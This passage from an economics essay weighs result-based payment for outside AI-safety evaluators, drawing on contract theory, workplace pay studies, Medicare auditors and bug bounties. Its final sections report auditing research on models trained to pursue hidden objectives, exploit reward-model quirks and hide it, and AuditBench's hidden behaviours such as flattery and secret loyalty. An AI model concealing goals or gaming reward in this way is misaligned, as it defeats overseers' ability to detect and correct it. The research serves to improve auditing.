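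Grants can weaken screening, though. A supplier in the model has to repay its loan even if it gets a bad result, so a bad supplier risks a loss by taking the job. An evaluator doesn't have to repay a grant. It still has something to lose if it could have spent the grant on other research, as with the $22.7 million, which was for general support. But if a donor has restricted the money to one evaluation, the evaluator loses almost nothing when its search fails, so even an unreliable evaluator will accept payment by results. Donors do give money for particular purposes. For example, Epoch AI also lists $600,000 for its computing budget. Anyone designing a result-based fee should therefore consider what else the evaluator could have done with its money, as well as how much it has.

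The nonprofits that could best afford to wait for payment may refuse to take it from AI labs. METR, for example, accepts no money from labs, so any payment by results would have to come from someone else.

Venture-funded evaluators have a finance cost because their investors expect a return. Open Philanthropy's *Apollo Research general support* records a $2,178,700 grant, which Apollo received as a nonprofit and did not have to repay. Its newer investors own part of the company. Goodfire and LMArena, a company that ranks models by users' votes, each raised $150 million, according to New Market Pitch's *What are the fundraising trends in the AI safety market?* New Market Pitch is a market-research vendor, so its figures deserve some caution. If investors want 25% a year, an invented but plausible figure, tying up $100,000 for six months costs about $12,000. That is more than half of the $20,000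 a reliable evaluator could expect to clear under the original planted-fault contract, which paid $150,000 for success and nothing in advance. Even a company with plenty of cash bears this cost, since it could have spent the money on growth.

Small evaluators most closely resemble Sun's suppliers. Some depend on grants such as those from the AI Safety Fund, which leading AI developers and philanthropic partners set up in late 2023 with just over $10 million. Frontier Model Forum's *Announcement of New AI Safety Fund Grantees* reports that more than 100 proposals competed in one round. If the fund had split all its money equally among 100 applicants, each could have paid for about one $100,000 search.

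These differences matter because the model assumes that every supplier has the same finance cost. When that cost varies, payment by results partly selects for wealth. Under the original contract, a well-funded evaluator with a 70% chance of finding the fault expects to be paid $105,000, which is $5,000 more than its costs, so it accepts. A small evaluator with an 80% chance expects $120,000, but if raising the money would cost it $25,000, it would expect to lose $5,000 and refuse, leaving the lab with the evaluator less likely to find the fault. The model also assumes that suppliers don't mind risk, which is plausible for an organisation with millions in reserve but not for one that could close after a single missed fault.

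### Whether anyone would lend against the fee

Lenders are unlikely to accept this fee as security, though it would solve the small evaluator's problem if they did. Sun notes that a supplier may legally need the buyer's consent to transfer its claim to a lender, and that the buyer may have the right to deduct what the supplier owes it from the payment. Confidentiality would also make it hard for a lender to judge the risk, because repayment would depend on the evaluator finding a flaw in a model that it may know only by a codename and may not be allowed to discuss with outsiders.

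Disclosing the result to lenders would not be enough. The fee is worth four times as much on average to a reliable evaluator as to an unreliable one, and lenders can't tell the two apart any better than the lab can. If they could, the lab wouldn't need a screening contract, because it could just look at which evaluators get cheap loans.

Venture investors avoid some of these difficulties by buying a share in all of a company's future income, so a single secret result matters less to them. When Apollo Research became a company, it pointed to fast-growing market demand for its research and evaluations. An evaluator may therefore be able to raise money against its future fees as a whole, even when nobody would lend against any one of them.

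Secrecy also causes a problem that borrowing cannot solve. The model requires a result that both the lab and the evaluator can verify, though lenders need not see it. If only the lab can see whether the evaluator found the fault, the lab can wrongly deny it and save $150,000, and a reliable evaluator that suspects this will turn down the contract.

### Keeping out evaluators who know nothing

Limited liability matters most with evaluators who have no real skill, because the risk of having to pay the lab would otherwise keep them away.

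*Only Valuable Experts Can Be Valued* (Babaioff, Blumrosen and colleagues, 2011) studies a payer, Alice, who wants a forecast from a self-proclaimed expert, Bob. Bob either knows the probabilities of some future outcome, at least approximately, or knows no more than Alice does. She wants a contract that an informed Bob accepts and an uninformed Bob refuses. The paper starts from a theorem by Olszewski and Sandroni (2007), who showed that, in the general case, if a contract guarantees an informed expert a positive payoff, an uninformed expert also has a strategy that guarantees him one.

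The theorem is easier to believe if one thinks of Bob as playing a game against nature, which picks the true probabilities. Whatever nature picks, some forecast earns Bob a profit under the contract. The minimax theorem of game theory then implies that Bob can choose his forecast at random, with suitable weights, and expect a profit in every case, even if he knows nothing about the true probabilities.

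Babaioff and colleagues get around this by restricting what an expert might know. An informed Bob's probabilities must come from some set P, which need not contain every possible distribution. They give fairly tight conditions on P under which screening is possible. These conditions relate to convexity; P is convex if any mixture of distributions in P is also in P.

An invented example shows why mixtures matter. The chance that a model will fail a later test is either 90% or 10%, and an informed expert knows which. Alice considers the two equally likely, so her own estimate is 50%. She offers to pay Bob $1 for a correct prediction and charge him $2 for a wrong one. An informed Bob expects 0.9 × $1 − 0.1 × $2 = $0.70. An uninformed Bob would lose 50 cents on average whatever he predicted, so he refuses.

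Suppose an informed expert might also know that the chance is exactly 50%. To attract this expert, the contract has to make some forecast profitable when the chance is 50%. An uninformed Bob can make the same forecast, so the contract no longer screens him out. But an expert who can only confirm Alice's own estimate wouldn't change any of her decisions. If she stops trying to attract such experts, she can go back to the contract that works. She can therefore screen only for experts whose information could change her decisions.

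For AI evaluation, this favours paying for specific findings. An evaluator that has found a planted fault knows almost for certain where it is, and someone who has not looked will rarely guess the right place. An estimate of the chance of a catastrophe is a much worse basis for payment, because an informed evaluator could arrive at almost any number, including the lab's own. An uninformed one can therefore pass as informed by repeating a plausible figure.

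In the example, though, Bob refuses only because he has to pay $2 when he is wrong. If Alice can't charge him, an uninformed Bob expects to earn 50 cents and accepts.

The same difficulty arises with a contract in *Testing Experts Who Can Learn* (2023), where the expert can gather evidence after signing, much as an evaluator does. Bob names an outcome that he claims is impossible. Alice pays him u, minus a penalty d if that outcome happens. Let α be the lowest chance of being wrong that a charlatan can guarantee by guessing at random. The charlatan can then average u − dα, which is a loss if d is large enough. An expert who can learn enough at a reasonable cost is wrong less often and still makes a profit. But if Bob can never owe Alice money, d cannot exceed u. The charlatan can then average at least u(1 − α), which is positive, so he always accepts the contract.

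The cost of doing the job can replace the penalty as a way to keep unreliable evaluators away, as it does in the original planted-fault contract. But a charlatan who skips the work avoids that cost and risks nothing by accepting the contract. So a lab that cannot impose penalties needs some assurance that the evaluator will do the search.

An evaluator's liability is limited partly by what it owns. METR's net assets at the end of 2024 would have covered a $100,000 penalty more than fifty times over, while a small firm might not survive one. Penalties would therefore favour wealthy evaluators, as late payment does.

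Hiring several experts at once may get around the 2007 theorem. *Screening of Informed and Uninformed Experts* (Barreras and Riascos, 2019) presents a simple contract for multiple experts that only informed ones accept. To use this idea, a lab would presumably have to ask several evaluators the same question. OpenAI instead gave largely different work to the four organisations it chose in November 2026.

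### Whether evaluators know how good they are

Screening relies on evaluators to sort themselves, which works only if they know their own chances of finding the fault. The original planted-fault contract attracts any evaluator that believes its chance is above two-thirds, so the lab selects for confidence. An unreliable evaluator that wrongly puts its chance at 80% will accept and lose $70,000 on average. A reliable one that underestimates its chance at 60% will refuse, although it would have gained $20,000.

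Overconfidence is a danger in such a young field. *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (Huo, 2026) reports many open questions about the science. METR caught its own overestimate of GPT-5.4 only because its staff went back over the model's apparent successes. An evaluator without that habit could overrate its own work for years with little correction from outside, since nobody may ever discover a flaw that it missed.

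Evaluators know a good deal about what goes into their work, such as how experienced their staff are, how many transcripts they read and how much computing they can afford. This probably gives them a rough idea of how they compare with others, but screening is more expensive when that idea is only rough. If evaluators' expected results rise with quality only half as fast as their real results do, the lab has to set the rate b twice as high before better evaluators expect to gain more from the contract than worse ones. The lab pays that higher rate on real results, so its costs rise accordingly.

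An evaluator's chances of finding a fault also depend on the access the lab gives it. A skilled team with narrow access may miss a fault that a mediocre team with full access would find. Under the terms of Transluce's pilot, OpenAI decides on requests for further access as they arise. This may be manageable when no fee depends on the findings, but if the evaluator were paid by results, the lab could change its chances of being paid after it had accepted the contract. The lab should settle access and the computing budget before it asks the evaluator to accept.

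### Whether the lab wants a better evaluator

Sun assumes that a better supplier is always worth more to the payer. But for a lab, a better evaluator is also more likely to delay a release or publish something embarrassing. Suppose finding a serious flaw early saves the lab s in accidents, lawsuits and repairs, and costs it h in delay and bad publicity. The lab gains from a more reliable evaluator only if s is greater than h.

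If h is greater, the lab can use the same kind of contract to find a lenient evaluator. Suppose the lab pays nothing in advance and $125,000 for a report that clears the model. A lenient evaluator clears 90% of models and a strict one 50%, and the work costs each of them $100,000. The lenient evaluator expects $112,500 and accepts, while the strict one expects $62,500 and refuses. With a flat fee, the lab would have to find out for itself who is lenient, so this objection to payment by results is more serious than a general worry about conflicts of interest.

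Some critics already doubt that labs want strict evaluators. Gyges argues that METR has too few staff to check Anthropic, and that they would probably have to recuse themselves if held to the independence standards of financial auditors. Gyges also writes that presenting METR as a meaningful check looks like an attempt to evade oversight. This suspicion is not evidence of Anthropic's motives. Since METR takes no fee from Anthropic, the suspicion also concerns the choice of evaluator and the lab's power over that evaluator. But a lab with such motives would have even more influence if it could also set the fee.

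But labs also have their own reasons to want bad news. A warning before its systems attacked Hugging Face would have been very valuable to OpenAI. Gyges quotes Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, who wants embedded evaluators to report incidents and to help assess training processes as well as finished models. A lab that only wanted a favourable verdict to publish would have little reason to give outsiders that much access. Still, promising access is easier than giving it, and the lab can later restrict it.

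This reply is most convincing for flaws that would hurt the lab itself. If most of the harm would fall on other people and the lab doesn't expect to pay for it, s may be small even for a dangerous flaw. The cost h depends on who will read the report. A confidential finding may delay a release, but it brings no bad publicity. The same lab may therefore want a strict evaluator to help its engineers and a lenient one to write the public assessment. Payment by results looks much safer for private work than for public assessments, unless someone other than the lab appoints the evaluator and sets the terms.

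| Assumption in the model | Fit with AI evaluators | Consequence for the design |
|---|---|---|
| The supplier keeps the advance | Poor for money it really spends on the job, good for whatever it can divert | The lab can advance the full cost and still screen with a bonus, if it supplies what it can in kind and checks the rest |
| Outside money is expensive | Poor for large nonprofits, better for venture-funded firms, probably best for small evaluators | Without an advance, the lab may lose good small evaluators; restricted grants weaken screening |
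| Nobody will lend against the fee | Good for a single fee, weaker for a company's future income as a whole | Small evaluators need an advance, and the evaluator must be able to verify the result |
| The payer cannot demand money back | Good for small firms, weaker for those with reserves | The evaluator needs some money or time of its own at stake |
| The supplier knows its own quality | Partial: it knows what goes into its work but not what it misses | Screening costs more and may select for confidence; the lab should fix access before signing |
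| The payer gains from quality | Depends on who would suffer from the flaw and who reads the report | A lab that pays by results for a public verdict may select for leniency |

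## Checking whether result-based pay attracts better people and firms

In Sun's model, good suppliers prefer result-based pay because they expect to earn more from it. Economists have tested this idea in many workplaces, though nearly always on employees rather than firms. Only selection, meaning who joins and who leaves, helps a lab tell evaluators apart, so the most useful studies measure it separately from effort.

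### Windscreen fitters

Safelite Glass Corporation, the largest installer of car glass in the United States, moved its fitters from hourly wages to a piece rate averaging about $20 per window in 1994 and 1995. *Performance Pay and Productivity* (Lazear, 2000) found that output per worker rose by 44% and profits also rose. According to VoxEU's *Edward Lazear*, about half of the gain came from extra effort and half from the selection of more productive fitters.

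An earlier version of the study, *Performance Pay and Productivity* (1996), shows how Lazear calculated this split. Safelite introduced the piece rate in stages, so most fitters worked under both systems. Lazear first compared all fitters on piece rates with all fitters on wages, allowing for the month and year, and found a difference of 0.36 in the logarithm of output. When he compared each fitter only with that fitter's own record, the difference fell to 0.20. He reads these numbers as 36% and 20%, but a difference in logarithms understates a large percentage rise. The exact figures are 43% and 22%, and this correction accounts for most of the gap between the two versions of the study. The same fitters therefore produced 22% more on piece rates than on wages, which leaves a further 17% for changes in who was doing the work.

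Lazear's numbers don't support the claim in *People, Practices, and Productivity* (Hoffman and Stanton, 2025), a survey of research on pay and hiring, that Safelite's gain was "largely driven by sorting". Even the 17% is an imperfect measure of selection, because it would also reflect any tendency to move better or worse fitters to the new system first, and Safelite started in lower-wage areas.

The record of who left is more direct evidence. Monthly turnover rose by about 0.7 percentage points after the switch, or roughly a fifth, but the productive fitters became more likely to stay compared with the rest. Under the piece rate, installing one more window a day went with a further fall of about 1.4 points in monthly turnover for a fitter near the top tenth. Paid sick leave also fell by almost 60%. Individual fitters took about as much as before, so nearly all of the fall came from frequent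 absentees leaving and healthier or keener people replacing them.

The evidence on who joined is weaker. Fitters hired after the switch installed 3.00 windows a day, compared with 3.17 for those hired earlier. Lazear argues that the newcomers were nonetheless better, because they had less experience and output rose quickly with experience. But he admits that his estimate of the experience effect partly reflects weak fitters leaving, so adjusting for experience probably makes the newcomers look better than they were.

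Safelite also guaranteed its fitters about $11 an hour, close to the old wage, if their piece-rate earnings were lower. Many fitters ended up on the guarantee. In Lazear's model, the guarantee gives the worst fitters no reason to leave, so average quality rises only because better people now find the job worth taking. Similarly, a bad evaluator has little reason to turn down a job if the lab advances all its costs, unless the job makes it give up other paid work. But Safelite's less productive fitters did leave more often, and Lazear suggests that the company may have lost patience with people who kept falling back on the guarantee. A lab could likewise stop hiring an evaluator that never earned its bonus, though it would need several contracts to notice.

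Lazear's test also assumes that fitters have time to discover how good they are by trying the job. At about three windows a day, a fitter does some 60 jobs in a month. An evaluator may do only a few large evaluations in a year, so it would take much longer to learn that it was poorly suited to the work.

Bad work at Safelite also came to light quickly, usually as a broken windscreen. Under one of the company's systems, the fitter responsible had to buy new glass and install it unpaid before starting any paid job. By contrast, a flaw that an AI evaluator misses may never come to light. Lazear and Shaw (2007), in *Personnel Economics*, note that employers pay for output where it is inexpensive to measure. Hedge funds pay traders by results because those results are quick and numerical, whereas commercial banks mostly pay lenders for their time because loans take years to mature. Most AI evaluation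 looks more like lending. Searching for a planted flaw is closer to trading, but is only part of an evaluator's work.

### Teachers in Rwanda

Safelite did not assign its pay systems at random, and new managers had arrived shortly before the pay change. In *Recruitment, effort, and retention effects of performance contracts for civil servants*, Leaver, Ozier and colleagues (2021) avoided both problems by randomising twice. They worked with the Rwandan government on hiring primary school teachers for 2016.

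The researchers first randomised how the jobs were advertised. They divided the jobs into 18 labour markets, each covering one district and one group of subjects. In seven markets they advertised a performance bonus of 100,000 Rwandan francs, about 15% of a year's salary, for the best fifth of teachers. In another seven they advertised a fixed bonus of 20,000 francs for everyone, which cost the same on average. The remaining four had a mixture. Half of a teacher's performance score came from pupils' learning, and half from the teacher's attendance, lesson planning and classroom practice.

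Once the new teachers had started their jobs, the researchers surprised them with a second randomisation. They assigned each of the 164 schools to one of the two bonuses, regardless of which one its new teachers had applied for. So that nobody lost out, they also paid every new recruit 80,000 francs for staying until the end of the year. No recruit turned down the new contract.

Some teachers had therefore answered different advertisements but worked under the same contract. Their incentives on the job were identical, so any difference in their pupils' learning comes from selection. Other teachers had answered the same advertisement but worked under different contracts, so any difference in their pupils' learning comes from effort. The estimates below are in standard deviations of pupils' test scores.

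| Effect of the performance bonus | First year | Second year | Both years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Selection (who applied and took the job) | −0.03 | 0.04 | 0.01 |
| Effort (how they worked once hired) | 0.06 | 0.16 | 0.11 |

By the second year the effort and selection effects add up to 0.20. Leaver and colleagues attribute about a fifth of this, 0.04, to selection, but that estimate is very uncertain. Its 95% confidence interval runs from −0.05 to 0.16, so the data are compatible with no selection effect and with one as large as the estimated effort effect. With only 18 labour markets, the experiment could measure effort much better than selection. An effect of 0.04 would still matter if it were real, because teachers differ less than pupils do. The researchers estimate that it would move an average teacher to above the 73rd percentile of teaching quality.

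The performance bonus did not attract applicants with better exam results, and recruits did no better on a test of their subject knowledge. If the contract did bring in better teachers, they were better in some way that the districts could not have seen in an application or a test. A lab would want a screening contract to have this effect, because it can't tell how good an evaluator is from the evaluator's publications and staff list.

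Recruits did differ in one measured respect, their generosity. The researchers gave each new recruit 2,000 francs to divide between themselves and school supplies for pupils. The typical recruit gave away a little over a quarter. Those who had applied for the performance bonus gave about 10 percentage points less than the others, but their pupils learned at least as much. Generosity in this test had almost no relation to how well a teacher taught.

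It would be risky to assume the same of AI evaluators. Test scores capture a good part of what a primary school wants from a teacher, but the quality of an evaluator's work depends a lot on things no contract measures, such as whether it follows up an odd result nobody asked about or insists on publishing one the lab dislikes. A less public-spirited evaluator could find just as many planted flaws and still be less likely to do these things.

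The Rwandan bonus was also small, averaging about 3% of salary, and teachers received their normal salary regardless of their results. Stronger incentives might have a larger effect, good or bad, on who applies.

### Later studies

Teachers in a chain of private schools in Pakistan showed clearer signs of selection. Hoffman and Stanton report an experiment by Brown and Andrabi (2023), who asked the teachers how much of their next raise should depend on performance. Each answer had roughly a one-in-three chance of taking effect. Teachers who wanted more than half of the raise to depend on performance were already about a third of a standard deviation better in teaching quality than the others. Randomly chosen schools then introduced performance pay, and good teachers began to move to them. After a year, though, these moves had created a gap of only 0.022 standard deviations in pupil learning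 between schools with performance pay and those without it.

Performance pay also worked much better for the teachers who had asked for it. Their pupils' results improved by 0.09 standard deviations, compared with 0.01 for teachers who had wanted a flat raise and got performance pay anyway. The second group also put more pressure on pupils and shouted more. The Rwandan study didn't find this pattern, so the pattern may not be general. But if it holds for evaluators, a lab would do better to offer a choice of contracts than to impose one, and it would learn something about the evaluators from what they chose.

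Selection mattered most in Wisconsin, where a reform let school districts abandon pay scales based on seniority. Good teachers moved to the districts that adopted flexible pay, and Hoffman and Stanton attribute about two-thirds of those districts' relative gain in achievement to this movement. Some of that gain must have come at the expense of the districts the teachers left. The same would happen if there were only a handful of evaluators. One lab could attract the best with a better contract, leaving the other labs with the rest until new evaluators entered the field.

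Two companies that weakened their incentives lost productive staff. A sales call centre cut commissions in one of its six divisions, lowering expected pay there by about 7%. The most productive sellers left in greater numbers, while the less productive ones stayed and sold about as much as before, and the company lost more revenue than it saved. A consulting firm reduced bonuses in some divisions and raised basic salaries to compensate, and its highly productive staff also became more likely to leave. The consulting firm's work is closer to an evaluator's, and its change better isolates the effect of tying pay to results, because the call centre cut pay as well as incentives.

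Steeper incentives can also attract worse applicants. Castro-Pires and Georgiadis (2025), whose model Hoffman and Stanton describe, show that this happens if the change in the contract is worth more to low-ability applicants than to high-ability ones, given what each could earn elsewhere. The result is theoretical and still has little field evidence behind it. Labs should still worry about it, because skilled AI researchers have unusually good alternatives and may not be tempted by even a generous bonus.

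There is more evidence that result-based pay selects for confidence. In a laboratory experiment by Larkin and Leider (2012), people who overestimated their own performance were more likely to choose a pay scheme that rewarded high output disproportionately. Hoffman and Burks (2020) studied American long-haul truckers, who earn by the mile. New drivers overestimated how far they would drive and were slow to correct themselves. Among equally productive drivers, the more optimistic ones were more likely to stay. The trucking firm profited from this, since it paid only for miles driven. A lab would benefit less from an overconfident evaluator, because it would also rely on that evaluator to find flaws in other models.

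### Money and commitment

Most evaluators are nonprofits, so studies of public service jobs may be a better guide than studies of windscreen fitting or call centres. Leaver and colleagues summarise three, with conflicting results. In Uganda, Deserranno (2019) found that the expectation of higher earnings discouraged public-spirited people from applying to be village health and sales promoters, and that the recruits worked less hard and left sooner. In Zambia, advertisements for community health workers that emphasised career prospects drew some less public-spirited applicants, but the people hired were just as public-spirited as other recruits and more talented, and health in their areas improved. In Mexico, higher basic salaries for civil servants attracted applicants who were both more skilled and more motivated.

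These three experiments varied the level of pay or what the advertisement promised for the future, not how far pay depended on results, so the Ugandan result is a warning about money in general. The Zambian case suggests one remedy, choosing carefully among the people the money attracts, but that requires plenty of applicants. The Rwandan districts had 1,246 qualified applicants. A lab looking for an outside evaluator has a handful of candidates, and two of the best known, METR and Apollo Research, have already ruled out result-based contracts. A lab that offered such terms would lose both, however good they were. It would learn which evaluators object to these contracts on principle, and those may well be among the most reliable.

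Another difficulty is that a fitter or a teacher receives the bonus personally, whereas a lab would pay an organisation. If the organisation still pays its researchers fixed salaries, the contract gives skilled researchers no particular reason to join. Selection would then work only through managers, who would have to judge their whole team's chances when deciding which contracts to accept. The organisation could pass the bonus on to its staff, but a nonprofit that attracts people through its mission might be reluctant to.

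### Paying firms by results

In most of these workplace studies, workers received some basic pay regardless of results. Safelite's fitters had their guarantee, the teachers had salaries, and the call-centre sellers had an hourly wage. The long-haul truckers were an exception because they earned by the mile, but that study found selection for optimism, not skill. The evidence that result-based pay selects for skill therefore comes from contracts that resemble an advance with a bonus on top. It doesn't show what happens when a supplier has to finance the whole job and wait to be paid.

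British governments have tried something closer to that in public services, called payment by results. The largest example was the Work Programme, which began in 2011 and paid contractors to find jobs for the long-term unemployed. Contractors received a small fee for each person who joined, but this fee shrank every year and then stopped. Most of the money depended on the person staying in work, and the first large payment usually came after six months of employment.

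Suppose a small charity working under these terms takes on 50 people a month and spends £1,000 on each, and that finding a job takes two months. With no fee at the start, it will have spent £400,000 over eight months before the first payment arrives. A charity that finds lasting work for 40% of its clients will eventually earn twice as much as one that manages 20%, but both need the same £400,000 first. A mediocre company with reserves can therefore take the contract, while a better charity without them cannot.

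The government dealt with this partly by hiring 18 large contractors, most of them private companies, which passed some of the work on to smaller organisations. A large contractor can advance money to a small one, but it can also pass on the same delayed terms, and many charities complained that they could not afford the wait. Britain's National Audit Office reviewed payment by results in 2015 and judged it hard to get right, and risky and costly for the departments that used it. Neither the Treasury nor the Cabinet Office was monitoring how such schemes worked across government. The Work Programme didn't offer ordinary fees to a comparable group of contractors, so we can't tell from it whether the providers who stayed out were better than the ones who took part.

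The comparison with AI evaluation is closest for small evaluators. A single search for a planted flaw takes much less time than keeping someone in work for six months, and a lab could pay within days of checking the answer. The wait is longer if payment depends on something that happens later, such as whether a model misbehaves after release. An evaluator would then need enough money to fund several unfinished contracts at once, as the charities did. Even if a large nonprofit has the reserves, its donors may not want their safety research grants used as working capital for a lab.

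## Choosing the result to pay on

Result-based pay screens evaluators only if reliable ones achieve the result more often than unreliable ones. The planted fault meets this condition, since reliable evaluators are four times as likely to find it. Sun assumes that a suitable result exists, but a lab would have to choose one.

The payer has four main options for measuring results. It can count the evaluator's findings, perhaps giving more weight to severe ones. It can compare the evaluator's report with a back-check, which is a second, independent measurement of the same thing. It can plant flaws in a model and see which ones the evaluator finds. Or it can release the model and wait to see whether anything goes wrong. A favourable verdict would be just as easy to check, but paying for one would encourage the evaluator to be lenient.

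| Signal | What it measures | When the answer arrives | Who can check it | How someone could game it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Number or severity of findings | How much the evaluator reports, which also depends on how flawed the model is | Within weeks, or later if the lab disputes a finding | Mainly the lab, which also pays | The evaluator pads or exaggerates its findings; the lab downgrades them |
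| Agreement with a back-check | Whether two evaluators reach the same answer | When the second evaluator finishes | Whoever appoints the second evaluator | Both report the answer that everyone expects |
| Success on planted flaws | Skill at finding that kind of flaw with the access provided | Within days | Whoever planted the flaw, and the evaluator once they reveal it | The evaluator guesses, or spots traces of the planting; the lab picks flaws that are too easy or too hard |
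| Incidents after release | Whether the model did harm that somebody noticed | After months or years | Mainly the lab, unless the harm is public | The lab hides incidents; the evaluator skips the work and hopes for the best |

### A share of the money recovered

Medicare, the American government's health insurance for elderly and disabled people, has long paid for findings. Four private firms, called recovery audit contractors, look for bills that Medicare should not have paid. Each covers one region and keeps 9–12.5% of whatever Medicare reclaims after appeals. The firm uses an algorithm to pick out suspicious bills, and a nurse or medical coder then usually reads the patient's file. In 2011, 37% of these manual reviews found an overpayment, 6% found an underpayment, and 57% found no error, which left the firm to bear the cost of the review.

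That year Medicare let the contractors start challenging unnecessary hospital stays, and the money reclaimed rose from $229 million in 2010 to $3.15 billion in 2012. *Monitoring for Waste* (Shi, 2024) estimated the effect by comparing neighbouring hospitals on opposite sides of a border between two contractors' regions, where one contractor audited far more than the other. Every dollar Medicare spent on monitoring saved it $24–29. About 89% of the savings came from admissions that hospitals stopped making, and 11% from money reclaimed. For every $1,000 saved, hospitals spent $178–218 on administration, mostly in 2011, including on software that checks whether a patient needs admitting.

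Patients don't seem to have suffered. From 2013 the contractors could not challenge a stay that crossed two midnights, so a stay was more likely to be audited if the patient reached the emergency department just after midnight rather than just before. Hospitals admitted fewer of the patients who arrived after midnight, but Shi found no increase in how many returned to a hospital within thirty days.

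These savings came from auditing, and we can learn little from them about the effect of the fee. Medicare did not run a comparable programme with salaried auditors, and Shi did not test whether the fee attracted better firms. The contractors in the Northeast and West audited far more than those in the Midwest and South, although all four were paid a percentage. The fee also rewards only the 11% of savings that contractors reclaim. A contractor that deterred hospitals from making any unnecessary admissions would have nothing to reclaim, and so would earn no fee.

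A percentage fee also makes doubtful findings worth pursuing. Suppose a contractor has reviewed a $10,000 hospital stay, would keep 10%, and thinks its case has a 30% chance of surviving an appeal. Its expected fee is $300 and defending the challenge might cost $100, so it goes ahead even though it will probably lose. If it loses, it only has to return the fee, but the hospital has paid for an appeal.

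Nobody knows how often the contractors were wrong. The inspector general of the US health department found that hospitals and other providers appealed only about 6% of the overpayments the contractors identified in 2010 and 2011, but won 44% of those appeals, so less than 3% of the findings were overturned. The true error rate may be much higher, since many bills are too small to be worth appealing. A backlog of appeals built up after the contractors turned to hospital stays, and in 2014 Medicare offered hospitals 68% of the disputed amounts to drop their pending appeals. By 2015 it had paused the programme to look into hospitals' complaints.

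Medicare has since made the fee harder to earn. In the original pilot, contractors had to return it only if they lost at the first level of appeal. Now they return it if they lose at any level, and they receive nothing until any second-level appeal is over. Medicare also cuts the number of bills they may review if they score below 95% for accuracy when another firm rechecks a sample of their findings, or if they lose 10% or more of first-level appeals. Only this last rule makes a wrong finding cost the contractor more than the fee it hoped to earn. An AI lab could copy that rule, but if it also copied the payment delay, small evaluators would wait even longer for their money.

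### Bug bounties and the cost of trying

Medicare contractors' findings are in dollars, so everyone can agree on their size. Security flaws in software have no natural price, so companies that run bug bounties set one themselves. They invite anyone to report a flaw, pay nothing in advance, and pay only for valid reports, usually more for severe flaws.

The maintainers of curl, a free data-transfer program used on a vast number of devices, ran a bounty from 2019 that paid up to $10,000 for a flaw. By 2025 people were using AI chatbots to write convincing reports of flaws that did not exist, and only about one submission in twenty described a real vulnerability. According to LWN, a news site for open-source developers, curl's lead developer, Daniel Stenberg, blamed the hope of a large reward for the fact that "every report is labeled critical". Stenberg tried making people declare whether they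 had used AI, but they stopped admitting it after three or four reports. Banned users could return the next day with a new account. The bounty closed on 1 February 2026.

Rewarding valid reports failed to screen out careless researchers because a bad report cost almost nothing to send. If a careful researcher spends $1,000 worth of time on a report with an 80% chance of being valid, they need a reward of at least $1,250 to break even. Someone who spends $1 having a chatbot write a report with a 1% chance of being valid profits on average from any reward above $100. Any reward that attracts the careful researcher therefore attracts the chatbot user too. The planted-fault contract screens out careless evaluators only because the search is expensive.

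Charging for invalid reports would solve the problem in this example. A $12 deposit, forfeited if the report is invalid, would turn the careless sender's expected profit into a small loss. The careful researcher would need only about $3 more in reward to offset the risk of losing the deposit.

GitHub, which hosts software projects, limits submissions instead. Under rules announced in July (GitHub, 2026), people without a good enough record on the bounty platform HackerOne get up to four submissions to establish one, so a bad report uses up one of their few chances. GitHub now pays the public $250 for a low-severity flaw and $10,000 for a critical one, but it pays invited researchers $1,000 and at least $30,000. To qualify for an invitation, a researcher must have found one critical flaw, two high, four medium or seven low. The limit on submissions will only work if people can't easily open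 new accounts, which is how they got round curl's bans. Markovic (2026), in *AI slop submissions force Google to freeze its open-source bug bounty*, reports that Google went further and on 1 October stopped accepting reports of product vulnerabilities in its open-source bounty, because it was getting more automated submissions and the vast majority of them were invalid.

It is hard to tell from curl's later experience how much of the trouble came from the money. curl's *Vulnerability Disclosure Policy* now rules out any reward, yet in *High-Quality Chaos* (2026), Stenberg reported that submissions were arriving at about double the 2025 rate. Their quality had recovered too, with 15–16% describing real vulnerabilities, and almost all the reporters now used AI. Ending the bounty may have driven away people who were only after the money, but AI tools had also become much better at finding bugs.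 The maintainers still had to check reports after the reward was removed, and in October, in *Do minor curl vulnerabilities in the open* (2026), Stenberg described them as overloaded and saw no end to the reports.

If a lab pays an evaluator for each finding, the evaluator can flood it with findings that take little effort to produce, and AI reduces that effort further. This can happen even if the lab hires only a few evaluators rather than dealing with many anonymous strangers.

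Counting findings is also harder than it looks, even when the finder is competent and unpaid. In November 2026, Anthropic's automated scanning service sent curl 45 claimed vulnerabilities at once. *curl on OSS-Scanner* (Stenberg, 2026) reports that the maintainers judged five to be vulnerabilities, 36 to be ordinary bugs, and three not to be bugs at all. Following the advice in the remaining one would have created the vulnerability it warned of. A contract could have paid for all 45 findings, for the 41 that identified a real problem, or for the five vulnerabilities. The maintainers had also recently raised their standard for calling something a vulnerability, which was reasonable for an overloaded project. A lab that did the same halfway through a contract would be cutting the evaluator's pay. If a lab pays by severity, a third party should probably decide what counts as severe.

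### Planted flaws and the effect of access

With a planted flaw, the payer knows the right answer in advance, so there is less to argue about. But if an evaluator doesn't find the flaw, it is hard to know why.

In March 2025, Samuel Marks and colleagues at Anthropic published an exercise in which they trained a model to pursue a hidden objective and asked four teams to find it. The model exploited known quirks of the scoring system used in its training, such as higher scores for recipes with chocolate, and had learned to hide that it was doing so. Three teams found the objective. They could inspect the model's internals and search its training data, while the fourth team, which failed, could only send the model messages. If Anthropic had paid only for success, the fourth team would have earned nothing, and nobody could have told whether it failed because its members were less skilled or because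 they had less access.

A later benchmark gives better evidence than one failure about whether access makes a difference, because it keeps the investigator the same. In *AuditBench*, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) trained 56 versions of a language model, each with one of 14 hidden behaviours, such as flattery or a secret loyalty to a country. An AI agent running on Claude Haiku 4.5 then investigated every version 16 times with each set of tools. When the agent could only chat with the target model, it identified the behaviour in 35.5% of runs. When a helper model also wrote many varied passages for the target to continue, the success rate rose to 58%. When the agent had a tool that altered the target's internal activity to make it more honest, the rate fell to 22.3%. More access can therefore lower an evaluator's success rate if the evaluator can't use it well.

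Success also depended on how the researchers had planted the behaviour. With the best tool, the agent succeeded more than 80% of the time on models that had learned the behaviour from documents describing it. The tool helped much less on models that had learned from conversations showing the behaviour, especially those that had also received the stronger training against confessing. Success also varied by behaviour. Through chat alone, the agent identified a behaviour concerning animal welfare in 60 of 64 runs, but deference to users in only 17. When Sheshadri and colleagues gave it the results of Petri, an automated auditing tool, it identified the animal welfare behaviour in 37 runs and deference to users in 41.

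A lab could therefore make almost any evaluator look good or bad by choosing the flaw and the access. If it wants to compare evaluators, it has to give them all the same flaws and access, and publish both before they sign. Even then, it will learn only which evaluator does best under those conditions. An evaluator that excels at reading a model's internals could lose to a mediocre one in a test that allows only chat.

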